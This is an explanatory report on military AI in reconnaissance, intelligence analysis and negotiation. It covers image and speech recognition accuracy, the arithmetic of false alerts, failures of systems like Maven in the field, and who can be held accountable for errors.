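# Military AI in reconnaissance, intelligence analysis and negotiation, and who answers for its errors

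## How machines enter intelligence work, and what it means to answer for a decision

Military intelligence is the work of finding out what other states and armed groups are doing, and are likely to do next, so that a commander or government can decide how to respond. In *AI and Expertise*, William Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes how decision-makers delegate observation and interpretation to people who can look where they cannot. Those people now delegate part of this work to software.

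Some of this software relies on machine learning, which means engineers fit it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. It then identifies vehicles in satellite images or words in a recorded call. Generative AI is the branch of machine learning that produces new text, images or sound. It includes language models, which learn to continue text and can therefore summarise, translate, answer questions and write drafts. Foreign ministries and research institutes are trying similar tools in negotiation.

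Armed forces have used decision-support systems (software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes) since the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). The early ones used intricate decision trees that specialists wrote and extended by hand, so an officer who distrusted an answer could in principle look up the rule behind it. Systems trained on data usually have no such rule to look up, which is one reason people have begun to ask who answers for the systems' mistakes.

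### One report, from request to decision

Intelligence services divide their work into stages. In the American version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), staff first plan and direct the work, then collect information and process it into a usable form, analyse it and write reports, deliver these to the people who need them, and finally evaluate the results. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations* divides the work differently, using "processing" for everything that turns collected information into intelligence, including analysis. This report treats processing and analysis separately because machines do different things in each.

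In an invented case, a general wants to know whether an armoured brigade on the far bank of a river is preparing to cross. The intelligence staff break the question into narrower ones (which roads, which radio networks, by what date) and ask for satellites, aircraft and listening posts to cover them. People still frame the request, and their framing affects the later work because everyone asked about a crossing looks for signs of one.

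Collection then brings in photographs, video, intercepted calls and open-source intelligence, which analysts draw from public material such as news, social media and commercial satellite images. It produces far more material than the staff could look at.

Machine learning is most established in the next stage, processing. Software draws boxes around probable tanks, turns speech into text and translates it. Analysis of drone video, once slow manual work, is increasingly automatic and continuous, according to The Cipher Brief's opinion article *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*. The article gives much of the credit to Project Maven, the Pentagon's computer-vision programme begun in 2017. It also describes a programme at the US National Security Agency (NSA) that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, so that analysts can sort through millions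 of intercepted foreign communications and read only the relevant fraction. The agency wants to go further, and its cybersecurity chief expects tasks that now take days or weeks to go "much faster", according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*.

In the analysis stage, someone has to work out what separate observations mean together, for example that tanks have moved closer to the water, radio traffic has dropped, and a local resident has posted a picture of bridging equipment. Language models are beginning to be used at this stage too. The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses them to summarise open-source material and answer analysts' questions through a chatbot. In April 2026 the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced AI "coworkers" that would help analysts draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with professional standards,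 but said they would not do the analysts' thinking. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis also disclosed that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described that report as the work of software alone. Even so, a person can answer for the decision to request the report and the decision to release it.

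At the delivery stage, the general receives the finished report but may not be able to tell from the page how it was produced. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, uses AI so routinely that it puts a standard notice on machine-made products. Its then director, Frank Whitworth, explained in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* that commanders, the defence secretary and the president need to know when no human has handled what they are looking at.

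The general then decides whether to reinforce the near bank, bomb the bridging equipment, or wait. Afterwards the staff assess what happened, which leads to new requests.

*Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025) proposes replacing this sequence with teams of officers and AI systems that collect, analyse and deliver at the same time. Grunspan is a retired CIA officer, and the other two work on digital strategy at the agency. Their proposal depends on large technical advances and does not describe present practice. For now, according to The Cipher Brief, an analyst may get machine-made correlations in seconds and then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate, for someone to validate the sources and for a superior to approve the text. Some of this delay is surely friction, as the article treats it, but it is also when a second person reads the report and puts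 their name to it. A service that removes the delay has to find another time for that.

### Finding, interpreting and recommending

The software in the river example could do three different jobs. It could find something, such as fourteen tanks in the tree line. It could interpret what it found, concluding that the brigade is preparing to cross. Or it could recommend an action, such as destroying the bridging equipment tonight. An International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) report on military decision-making uses nearly the same categories, describing systems that turn sensor data into descriptive analyses, predictions and "prescriptive courses of action".

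Finding, interpreting and recommending differ in how well anyone can check the result. An analyst can check a claim about fourteen tanks against the photograph. To check a claim about intentions, the analyst may have to wait for events, and these can mislead, because a brigade that meant to cross may call it off when the other side reinforces. Recommendations are harder still to judge, since nobody sees what would have happened if the general had chosen the rejected option. So when a system tests well at finding things, we learn little about how well it, or a different system connected to it, interprets or recommends.

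American intelligence analysts already work under a rule that separates the first two jobs. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US agencies, and its *Objectivity* sets out standards that require analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. A language model can easily blur that line, because a summary that mixes fact and inference still reads well.

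Finding can also turn into interpreting unnoticed. On its page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, NGA credits its Maven software with locating objects faster and directing analysts to "abnormal or significant activity". Counting trucks is finding, but flagging them as abnormal requires a standard of what is normal on that road, which makes it a modest form of interpretation. The effect extends to legal judgements. *Deciding with AI Systems*, from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, points out that software can shape how officers classify people as fighters or civilians even when it never makes that classification itself. In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that when several systems feed one another, an error in one can compound through the whole planning process.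 If a detector mistakes farm machinery for tanks, a summary will repeat the mistake, and a recommendation three steps removed from the photograph will build on it.

### What it means to answer for a decision

Suppose the general orders the strike and the "tanks" turn out to be tractors, with families sheltering beside them. People will say that someone must be held accountable. They often use the word loosely, but the political scientist Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it narrowly as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify what he or she did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union, but his definition is not specific to it.

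The forum may be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office, a professional tribunal or even a journalist. Consequences range from criminal penalties and discipline to forced resignation or a ruined public reputation. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, whether or not the forum imposes any. Without that possibility, the actor is only supplying information. For the same reason, he does not count openness as accountability. An air force that publishes its strike data has helped a forum do its work but has not yet had to answer to one.

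Answering for a decision is different from causing harm, deserving moral blame or being legally liable. In the example, the detector's error, a cloudy day and a hurried analyst may all be causes, but the detector cannot answer for the harm because it cannot explain itself to a board or suffer a penalty. Establishing causes is still part of holding people to account. The *Introduction* to a later Cambridge volume on accountability cites the political scientist Johan Olsen, who lists it alongside applying standards and sanctioning misconduct. Moral blame concerns what a person deserves. The analyst may deserve blame without ever being called to an inquiry, and the general may have to face an inquiry that finds nothing to blame. Legal liability requires the breach of a particular legal rule, or some other ground on which the law makes a person pay. Courts are only one of several forums where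 people answer for their decisions, and a commander who has broken no law can still lose a command.

For a person to be answerable for a decision in a way that is both real and fair, four conditions have to hold:

1. There is an identifiable person whose decision it was.
2. That person knew, or could have known, what made the decision wrong.
3. That person could have acted otherwise.
4. Some body can demand an explanation and impose consequences.

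The requirements for an identifiable person and a body with power come directly from Bovens's definition. Those for knowledge and control come from a much older moral and legal idea about when it is fair to blame someone. Institutions do not always require knowledge and control. A minister may resign over a blunder that nobody had reported upwards, and Bovens recognises this as a working form of accountability but notes the moral objection that the penalty may be out of proportion to what the individual did. A forum that punishes a named officer who could neither have known nor have acted differently is scapegoating that officer.

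Software can make each of these conditions harder to meet. Large organisations already have what Bovens, following earlier writers, calls the problem of many hands: so many people touch a decision that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. A trained system adds more people, such as the contractors who labelled its examples and the official who approved it for use. Users know less about what they are acting on when they cannot see why a system gave its answer. They are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should have led them to doubt it. The ICRC expects that bias to be strongest under stress and warns of the officer who becomes a "human rubber stamp", launching an attack solely on the basis of the system's output. Such an officer has formal control, but whether they had the time, information or permission to refuse must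 be established case by case.

American intelligence policy has tried to secure all four on paper. Under ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive for the US intelligence agencies, staff remain "responsible and accountable" for what they conclude with the help of AI. Agencies must tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, and staff must be able to challenge and reject its findings "when appropriate". Each agency must also audit its systems periodically. The directive weakens these safeguards by making staff in general responsible rather than a particular person, by excusing agencies from telling recipients when secrecy or operations prevent it, and by leaving each agency to audit the systems it uses.

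An accountability gap exists when a decision causes harm and no forum can make anyone answer for it. AI does not necessarily create one. Philosophers have argued since 2004 over a narrower "responsibility gap", which *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) summarises as a worry that shared human-machine work obscures who is responsible. However, a conventional intelligence report leaves out most of the reasoning behind it, including rival hypotheses and doubts about sources, and The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that well-designed AI tools could preserve those steps in a searchable, auditable log. An inquiry that managed to obtain such a log could establish what an analyst knew far better than one with only the finished report.

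### Why negotiation belongs with intelligence

A diplomat preparing for ceasefire talks over the same river relies on much the same work. Software can find every statement the other side has made about the crossing points, interpret which demands are firm, and recommend an opening offer. An article in The Cipher Brief describes an imagined ambassador who, in the half hour before meeting a foreign counterpart, questions an AI system about the latest threats, tests an assumption against other scenarios and receives a validated assessment. That assessment would serve as both an intelligence report and a negotiating brief. The article claims that elements of this scenario already exist.

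In both settings a machine shapes a judgement that a person signs. A general who signs an order may later have to explain it to a superior or a court, and an ambassador who signs an agreed text may have to explain it to a minister who answers to parliament. Even when it is clear who signed, it is harder in diplomacy to prove that somebody could have known better. Investigators can examine the wreckage of a wrong strike, but a concession that a better brief would have avoided leaves no physical evidence, and the other side has good reason to keep quiet about it.

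### What kinds of evidence there are

Some researchers test software on data for which they already know the right answers. Others give people advice from a machine, some of it wrong, and record when people follow it, or put language models and human players into invented crises and negotiations. Outside the laboratory, the evidence consists of official statements, budgets, contracts, press reports and an occasional inquiry into a particular failure, such as the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Laws and philosophical arguments bear on who should answer for errors, but they cannot show how well a system works.

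Secrecy skews the available evidence on military AI. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) found little open scientific literature on its subject and had to rely on commercial products. The researchers asked Microsoft's Copilot assistant about military uses, including negotiation training, and got somewhat different suggestions when they repeated a conversation on another day. The model behind Copilot was already ageing then and is far behind current ones. Spending is also hard to trace. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) puts Pentagon spending on AI-driven programmes since 2016 at $75 billion or more, excluding secret programmes and those where the extent of AI use is unclear. It also reports that the Pentagon has halved the staff of the office that oversees much of its testing.

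Someone has usually chosen which information becomes public. Agencies tend to announce successes, while leaks and inquiries tend to concern failures. Outsiders can't calculate an error rate from either, because that requires a count of all cases, including the thousands in which nothing seemed worth reporting. They have such counts mostly for laboratory tests, where the images are often public and no adversary is trying to hide.

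## Technical tests of image recognition

Finding things in images is the job whose results are easiest to check, and there are too many images for people to review by themselves. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, an American satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

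### From a photograph to a point on a map

To train software to find mobile missile launchers, engineers start with images in which people have drawn a box around every launcher and labelled it. The software predicts boxes for these images, and a formula measures how far they are from the ones people drew. The training program then makes small adjustments to millions of numbers inside the software to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the software can draw boxes on images that nobody has labelled.

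Careless labelling makes a detector less accurate. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a book about Project Maven, told The Wire China that the project first used volunteers from the armed services to label images. Their work was inconsistent, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. Commercial firms then took over with varying success, and NGA now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

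A satellite scene can be tens of thousands of pixels wide, while a typical detector accepts images only a few hundred pixels on each side. Shrinking the scene to fit would reduce a truck to a dot. The software instead cuts the scene into tiles, which usually overlap so that a vehicle on the edge of one tile appears whole in the next.

The detector produces boxes for each tile and gives each box a class, such as "launcher", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software removes duplicate boxes around the same object and discards every box that scores below a threshold someone has chosen in advance, such as 0.5.

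An image recognition system's confidence score may not match the probability that its detection is correct. Engineers can check this by collecting all the detections that scored about 0.9 and counting whether nine in ten are right. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time while its stated confidence was 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data, according to Livingstone (2026) in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*.

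The detector treats each frame of drone video as a separate picture and draws boxes around the vehicles it finds. Tracking software then links the boxes from frame to frame. It uses a vehicle's speed and direction to estimate where its box should be in the next frame, then picks the closest similar box. An operator can then follow one truck instead of counting it again in every frame, and can ignore a false alarm that lasts a single frame. Tracking is weakest when a vehicle passes under trees, where the software may lose it, or close to a similar vehicle, where the software may swap the two.

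Finally, the software calculates the object's location on the ground from its place in the image, the camera's position and angle, and the terrain's height. An error in any of these puts the object in the wrong place on the map. Frank Whitworth, NGA's former director, said in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis* that "you can detect all you want", but without an accurate location "you have a problem". On the Maven Smart System, the US military's platform for analysis and targeting, a detection appears as a yellow box on the live feed, and CSIS says people are responsible for validating the label.

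### Comparing images and asking questions about them

Change-detection software helps analysts who do not know what to look for by showing them what has changed since an earlier image, such as one from last week. It aligns two images of the same place so that each pixel matches the same patch of ground, corrects for differences in lighting, and marks the areas that still differ. Shadows, snow and harvests also change an image, so engineers train the software on examples of changes that matter and changes that do not. Radar satellites help because they work at night and through cloud. Vantor, formerly Maxar Intelligence, combines radar and optical images in the change-detection service it sells to NGA, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Vantor Lands NGA Luno B Contract for AI Change Detection*.

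Brett Markham, NGA's deputy director, told Congress that automated change detection, feature extraction and pattern recognition do about 30% of "basic analytic work" (Markham, 2026, *National Security Space Programs*). His testimony gives no figures for how often the tools are right.

Vision-language models, a newer kind of system, answer questions about an image in words. They convert the image into numbers that a language model can process together with the question, so an analyst can ask how many trucks are parked north of the bridge even if no one has trained a truck detector. However, an answer of "seven" is harder to check than an image with a box drawn around each truck.

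Researchers test these models with benchmarks, which are sets of images and questions with known answers. *OmniEarth* (2026) tested 19 models on 28 tasks using 9,295 images and found weaknesses in fine detail, reasoning and robustness. Large scenes are particularly difficult. The XLRS-Bench benchmark uses whole satellite scenes instead of cropped tiles and, according to *One Adapter, Every Resolution* (2026), scores its questions as multiple choice. On this and another very-high-resolution test, most of the scores collected in *Data-Driven Vision-Language Models for Remote Sensing* (2026) fall between 20% and 50%. Questions about quantities are also hard. In *USAI-Quant* (2026), which concerns urban planning, overall accuracy stayed below 50% even when the models could choose from a list of answers.

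People do better on such material, though not perfectly. On *XLSAR-Bench* (2026), a test using extremely large radar images, 20 experts scored between 70% and 100% depending on the task, and had the most trouble with counting. The low machine scores do not show how well the best current systems perform, because the survey compares mainly models specialised for satellite images, and the comparison in *XLSAR-Bench* includes Qwen2.5-VL, which dates from early 2025.

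### Precision, recall and rare targets

A single percentage can conceal most of what a commander needs to know about a detector. Two measures are more useful. Precision is the share of a system's alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of the things sought that it finds:

precision = correct alerts ÷ (correct alerts + false alerts)

recall = correct alerts ÷ (correct alerts + missed objects)

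Suppose the search area near the river fills 100,000 tiles, of which 100 contain a launcher. The detector has a recall of 90%, so it finds 90 of them. Its false-alarm rate is 1%, so it also raises false alerts on 999 of the 99,900 empty tiles. The staff receive 1,089 alerts, of which 90 are right, a precision of about 8%.

Nothing is wrong with the arithmetic or, necessarily, with the detector. Launchers are simply rare. If *p* is the share of tiles that contain a launcher, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

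precision = *rp* ÷ (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When *p* is one in a thousand, even a small *f* produces far more false alerts than there are launchers. If the same detector searches an area where 10,000 of the 100,000 tiles contain a launcher, it raises 9,900 alerts, of which 9,000 are correct, and its precision rises to 91%. A developer who tests on images in which launchers are common can therefore report a much higher precision than the detector will achieve over mostly empty country.

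Accuracy, the share of all tiles classified correctly, is an even worse guide. Software that never raised an alert would find no launchers, yet it would classify 99.9% of tiles correctly, compared with 99.0% for the detector in the first search.

Moving the threshold trades missed launchers against false alerts. With invented but plausible figures for the same 100,000 tiles:

| Threshold | Launchers found | False alerts | Total alerts | Precision |
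|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 of 100 | 4,995 | 5,093 | 2% |
| Middle | 90 of 100 | 999 | 1,089 | 8% |
| High | 60 of 100 | 50 | 110 | 55% |

The best setting depends on what happens after an alert. If an analyst spends a minute on each tile, the middle setting cuts the work from about 1,670 hours to 18 but misses ten launchers. That trade-off is well worthwhile if the analyst recognises the false alerts. If crews fired on every alert without checking, they would hit about eleven empty places for each launcher. Whoever set the threshold chose between these risks, and an inquiry could ask that person to justify the choice if someone recorded the setting and the reason for it.

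Researchers often use average precision to compare detectors without picking a threshold. They plot precision against recall as the threshold changes and measure the area under the curve, with 100% as a perfect score. A predicted box usually counts as correct if its overlap with the human-drawn box is at least 50% of the total area the two cover. A stricter version of the metric averages the scores over required overlaps from 50% to 95%.

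### What the Pentagon has published about Maven

The best-known military figures date from 2024, when Bloomberg published Pentagon data on Maven. The software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times was still quoting these figures in 2026, but they are out of date because Maven's developers have kept collecting images and retraining the software. The figures were also hard to interpret from the start, because "correct" could mean the share of alerts that were right or the share of objects that Maven found and named. Without a false-alarm rate, nobody can work out how many of a day's alerts are likely to be right.

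A week after combat trials of Maven began in December 2017, the software was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. But Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, reports that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time, and that special operators in Somalia at first found it useless and disconnected it. The two accounts may concern different versions or places. Both could also be true of the same software, just as the imaginary launcher detector finds 90% of launchers although 92% of its alerts are wrong.

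Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to say whether algorithms were better or worse than humans, partly because it had no human baseline. Team members also argued that the comparison was unfair, since a machine can search territory that no human staff could cover and pass on what it finds for a person to verify. This is a reasonable argument for using a detector that is less accurate than an analyst on any given picture, because it can check pictures that analysts would never reach. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at West Point, similarly says that algorithms can exceed people at scale, "but not necessarily in accuracy".

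Newer official figures mostly describe speed and volume. Markham testified in March 2026 that NGA's part of Maven produces millions of detections and has over 30,000 active users, and that commands report finding objects of interest up to 80% faster "in some cases". Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that the best measure of the agency's year was how quickly it ran inference, the step in which trained software processes new images, and that delays there had improved by 80% in a year. On accuracy, NGA says Maven has improved models "to meet or exceed human" performance in detection, classification and tracking, but gives no score or test conditions. It has also begun a pilot to accredit computer-vision models for reliability.

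Image recognition may well match humans, as claimed, for some objects in some places. An officer deciding whether to trust an alert needs to know which objects and places, and speed figures don't show that. A later inquiry into whether the officer could have known better would need the same information.

### Why scores fall in the field

The clearest examples of detectors failing in new environments come from Maven. Its engineers trained the early algorithms largely on drone footage from the Middle East. When the military used them in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different, accuracy fell to 30% or lower, Manson told The Wire China. In Ukraine, the software could not recognise objects in snow or distinguish an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off, which made it useless for assessing damage. Detection scores there dropped to between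 10% and 30%.

A detector learns whatever separates tanks from background in its training images, and in desert footage this may include the colour of the sand. Retraining can fix this. In Ukraine, the Americans gathered new satellite images of Russian tanks, the companies retrained their algorithms, and scores began to recover. But this took time, which an army has little of in the opening days of a war. In *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) advise analysts to anticipate errors by learning the limits of a system's training data.

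*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight families of publicly available detectors work without military training data. A European defence project had filmed people, cars, tanks and other armoured vehicles at sites in France and Norway and kept the footage private, so no public model could have trained on it. The detectors had to recognise only two classes, "person" and "vehicle", and the required overlap was a lenient 0.5. Even so, the best detector reached an average precision of only 29.3%.

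Small objects seen from the air were the hardest to detect. On the stricter measure, no model reached 10% for them, while most exceeded 50% on large objects. Extra training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities raised the best aerial score at the lenient overlap threshold from 18.7% to 27.1% but made the detectors worse at ground-level views. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images remains crucial. Their figures are a starting point for such training and are weak evidence about a system like Maven, which has already had years of it. The scores also understate how useful the detectors would be to a soldier, because some detectors trained on civilian pictures found the tank but scored badly for leaving its gun barrel outside the box.

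Poor images reduce performance further. A drop of sea spray can interrupt tracking on a vessel with a single camera, according to Manson. *COD10K-C* (2026) added damage such as blur, rain and compression to a standard test of finding camouflaged objects, which until then had used mostly clean photographs. The damage could lower performance by a large margin.

Opponents use camouflage to make detection fail. At the Dutch defence research institute TNO, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. On the stricter version of average precision, it scored 86.6 out of 100 for uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on 303 photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting or specialised multispectral covers. Most of the vehicles were still plainly visible in these close-up,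 ground-level pictures. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart when branches or nets hid their distinguishing features.

The researchers then used generative AI to add artificial camouflage to the training photographs, which raised the score on real camouflage to 69.9 without harming performance on uncovered vehicles. Adding only black bars to the photographs raised it to 62.6, so much of the improvement came from practice with partly hidden vehicles. The image generator could not portray multispectral camouflage convincingly until the team gave it 14 pairs of examples. An army can therefore prepare its detectors for known camouflage, but a new covering may work until someone obtains pictures of it.

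Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, said in an Air Force Times article that automatic targeting catches "less than half" of targets because the rest are camouflaged. This is a developer's estimate from the front, and no published test supports it. Matviyuk considers the technology effective against targets in the open.

Decoys create the opposite error, a false detection. A detector will probably mark an inflatable launcher as a real one, and an ordinary test may even count this as correct, since the person who labelled the photograph could have made the same mistake. Infrared or radar images may expose the decoy, as may a few weeks of observation in which it never moves.

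Rare objects are difficult to recognise because engineers have few pictures to train the software on. The US military began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels, and has since demonstrated software that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson said that even with an enormous amount of data, accuracy is "not where anyone would want it to be".

### An offline assistant for image analysts

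Analysts often identify an object by comparing it with a technical manual, which a language model might help them read. Armed forces usually cannot send classified images or manuals to a commercial model over the internet. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (September 2026) built a system for the Brazilian Air Force that runs on an offline laptop. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model first fetches documents and then answers from them. The software cuts the manual into short passages, turns its diagrams into written descriptions, finds the 20 passages closest to a question and gives the language model at most the best five. Answers can cite the source so that the analyst can check them.

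The researchers gave the system and four air force image analysts ten multiple-choice questions about electromagnetic waves and antennas, based on the air force's manual for identifying electronic targets. The analysts could consult the manual. Three of them scored 10 and the fourth scored 8, and they took 26.5 minutes on average. The system scored 8 in 7.1 minutes.

This matches only the lowest of the four human scores, although Dantas and colleagues describe it as matching the human score. A ten-question test is also very imprecise, since 8 right answers are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 44% and 97%. The model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, was fast partly because it had to give only the letter of each answer. When it also had to write a short justification, it still scored 8 but took 20.3 minutes, longer than the quickest analyst. A smaller model, Llama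 3.1, fell from 7 right answers to 5 when it had to add justifications. On such modest hardware, then, producing the explanation that would let an analyst check an answer takes up most of the time saved. Both models are old and small by late 2026 standards, and stronger ones might not have the same trade-off.

Although the system can accept pictures, the test contained only text questions. In a separate exercise, the four analysts wrote a reconnaissance report from an image by hand and rated the task's mental demand at 6 out of 7, which suggests that they would welcome help. None of them wrote a report with the system, so the study does not show whether it would help them write faster or better reports. The researchers plan to test this next.

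### What the building is used for

Even a perfect detector would report only what is visible. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven picked out a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) reports that a survivor said he and the two friends who died were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. A test of object detection would count Maven's alert as a success whichever account is right, because there was a vehicle.

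Buildings pose the same problem over a longer period. A detector may outline a roof exactly and locate it to within a metre, while the database still lists the building as a barracks years after the soldiers left. Change detection would help if the new occupants had put up a wall or marked out a playground, and if someone compared recent images with old ones and corrected the entry. Sometimes the evidence is outside the imagery, as with the school in Minab, which had its own website and which American planners reportedly struck on the basis of outdated intelligence.

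## Technical tests of speech, translation and news analysis

Websites, news reports and intercepted calls often contain information about a building that a photograph cannot show, such as who uses it. Software that processes speech or text usually works in several steps, and each step treats the previous step's output as correct. A good score on one step therefore does not guarantee that the text an analyst finally reads is accurate.

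### From an intercepted call to a searchable text

Suppose a listening post near the river in the earlier example records thousands of hours of radio and telephone traffic. A speech detector first picks out the stretches that contain voices. A second program identifies the language so that the right speech recogniser can transcribe it. Speaker-matching software compares each voice with recordings of known people. Translation software then turns the transcript into the analyst's language, and an index lets the analyst search it by name, place or topic.

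Later steps can rarely repair errors made in earlier ones. If the detector discards a faint sentence, the recogniser never receives it. If the language-identification program mistakes Persian for Arabic, the transcript will be nonsense. Translation can hide these errors. Anyone who reads Arabic would notice a garbled Arabic transcript, but translation software tends to turn it into fluent English, and an analyst who reads only English has no reason to be suspicious. Some models translate directly from the audio, which removes one source of error but leaves no transcript to check.

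The usual measure of a transcript is its word error rate, for which *Beyond EER* (2026) gives the standard formula:

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) ÷ *N*

*S* is the number of words the software replaced with others, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number of words in the correct transcript. Because added words count as errors, the word error rate can exceed 100%. In *Arab Voices* (2026), a comparison of 14 models, one model reached 326% on the Arabic of northern Iraq.

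This formula counts all errors equally, regardless of how they affect the meaning. If an officer says "do not cross the bridge before dawn" and the software writes "do cross the bridge before dawn", it has left out one of seven words, a word error rate of 14%, and reversed the order's meaning. If it writes "don't cross the bridge before dawn", a strict scorer counts one replacement and one omission, or 29%, although the meaning is the same.

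Errors also add up along the chain. Suppose the software identifies the language correctly in 95% of calls, transcribes 90% without an error that matters, and translates 90% without one. If the errors are independent, the share of calls that come out fully right is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77

or about 77%. In practice the errors are probably not independent, since a bad line is likely to spoil every step at once. With the same three rates, the share could be as low as 75%, if no call suffers more than one error, or as high as 90%, if the errors always fall on the same calls. Nobody can work out the true figure from separate scores for each step. Someone has to run the same recordings through the whole chain and compare the result with what a competent linguist makes of them.

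### Noise, radio and dialect

Speech recognition works very well on clear, planned speech. In *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026), software transcribed American radio almost as consistently as two people transcribing the same audio. OpenAI's Whisper is free, runs on a laptop and remains the most widely used open speech recogniser. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, measured its word error rate at 3.5% on clear English recordings and 34.5% on 1,200 clips of speech mixed with noise. These were different recordings, so noise may not explain the whole gap.

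Average error rates hide how much transcripts vary in quality. *Utilizing Multimodal Data for Edge Case Robust Call-sign Recognition and Understanding* (2024) reports that the best recogniser then available had a mean word error rate of 26.8% on one collection of air-traffic radio. But about a quarter of the transcripts had a rate of 40% or more, and 9% had a rate above 60%. An analyst told only the average would trust those transcripts too much. The radio-broadcast researchers' software could partly help, because it labels each clip by its sound quality alone, using signs such as weak speech or long silences, so that users know which transcripts are likely to be bad.

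A test funded by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closer to military radio. Janak, Dozier and colleagues (2025), in *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing*, played 29 people 60 recordings of a voice spelling out licence plates in the NATO alphabet ("Alfa", "Bravo"). They had first compressed the sound as digital radios do, then corrupted it with transmission errors in bursts of varying length. Each person could hear each recording only once. Google's recogniser and two sizes of Whisper did the same task.

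People did significantly better than the speech recognisers in almost every condition, and their lead grew as the bursts got longer. Whisper matched them only on the least damaged recordings. The people were online volunteers, so trained radio operators might have done better still, but the recognisers were general-purpose versions from about 2023 that nobody had adapted to the task.

Dialect affects speech recognition at least as much as noise does. Arabic recognisers learn mostly from Modern Standard Arabic, the language of writing and broadcasting, but it is nobody's mother tongue, and people on the telephone speak in dialect. *Almieyar* (Ghahroodi, Madkoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 systems on 13.7 hours of new recordings, in which native speakers of 17 dialects described pictures aloud, so no model could have been trained on them. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-4o-transcribe, had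 a word error rate of 35%, ranging from 28% on Iraqi and Ahwazi speech to 50% on Egyptian. Some of these errors are harmless, since many dialect words have no agreed spelling.

Newer systems do better, at least in their makers' tests. *Sada-ASR* (Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech recogniser that the Dubai company EchoNova built for customer-service calls. In the company's own 120-hour test of standard Arabic and eight dialects, the recogniser's word error rate was 11.7%, lower than that of 11 competitors, but on Lebanese speech it was still 25%. The fall from 35% to 11.7% does not measure a year's progress, because the recordings differ and the second set includes standard Arabic, which is easier. *Arab Voices* covers dialects of more interest to armies than to call centres, and the lowest error rates on these were far higher, at 34% for the speech of Sanaa in Yemen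 and 69% for that of northern Iraq.

A speech recogniser is likely to get an unfamiliar surname wrong every time it occurs in a call, in which case a search for the name never returns the call and nobody learns that the call exists. If errors were random, a recogniser that got one word in four wrong would miss all three mentions of a name in only one call in 64. Searching for near matches helps. GPT-4o-transcribe got 35% of words wrong in the dialect test but only 16.5% of characters, so many of its wrong words were nearly right. Janak and colleagues matched each garbled word to the closest word in the NATO alphabet, which has few words. With thousands of surnames, searching for near matches would also return the wrong people.

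### Matching a voice to a person

Speaker-matching software converts a voice into a list of numbers, compares it with the list for a known person, and declares a match if the two are similar enough. Somebody has to set that threshold, as with image detectors. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the software wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person.

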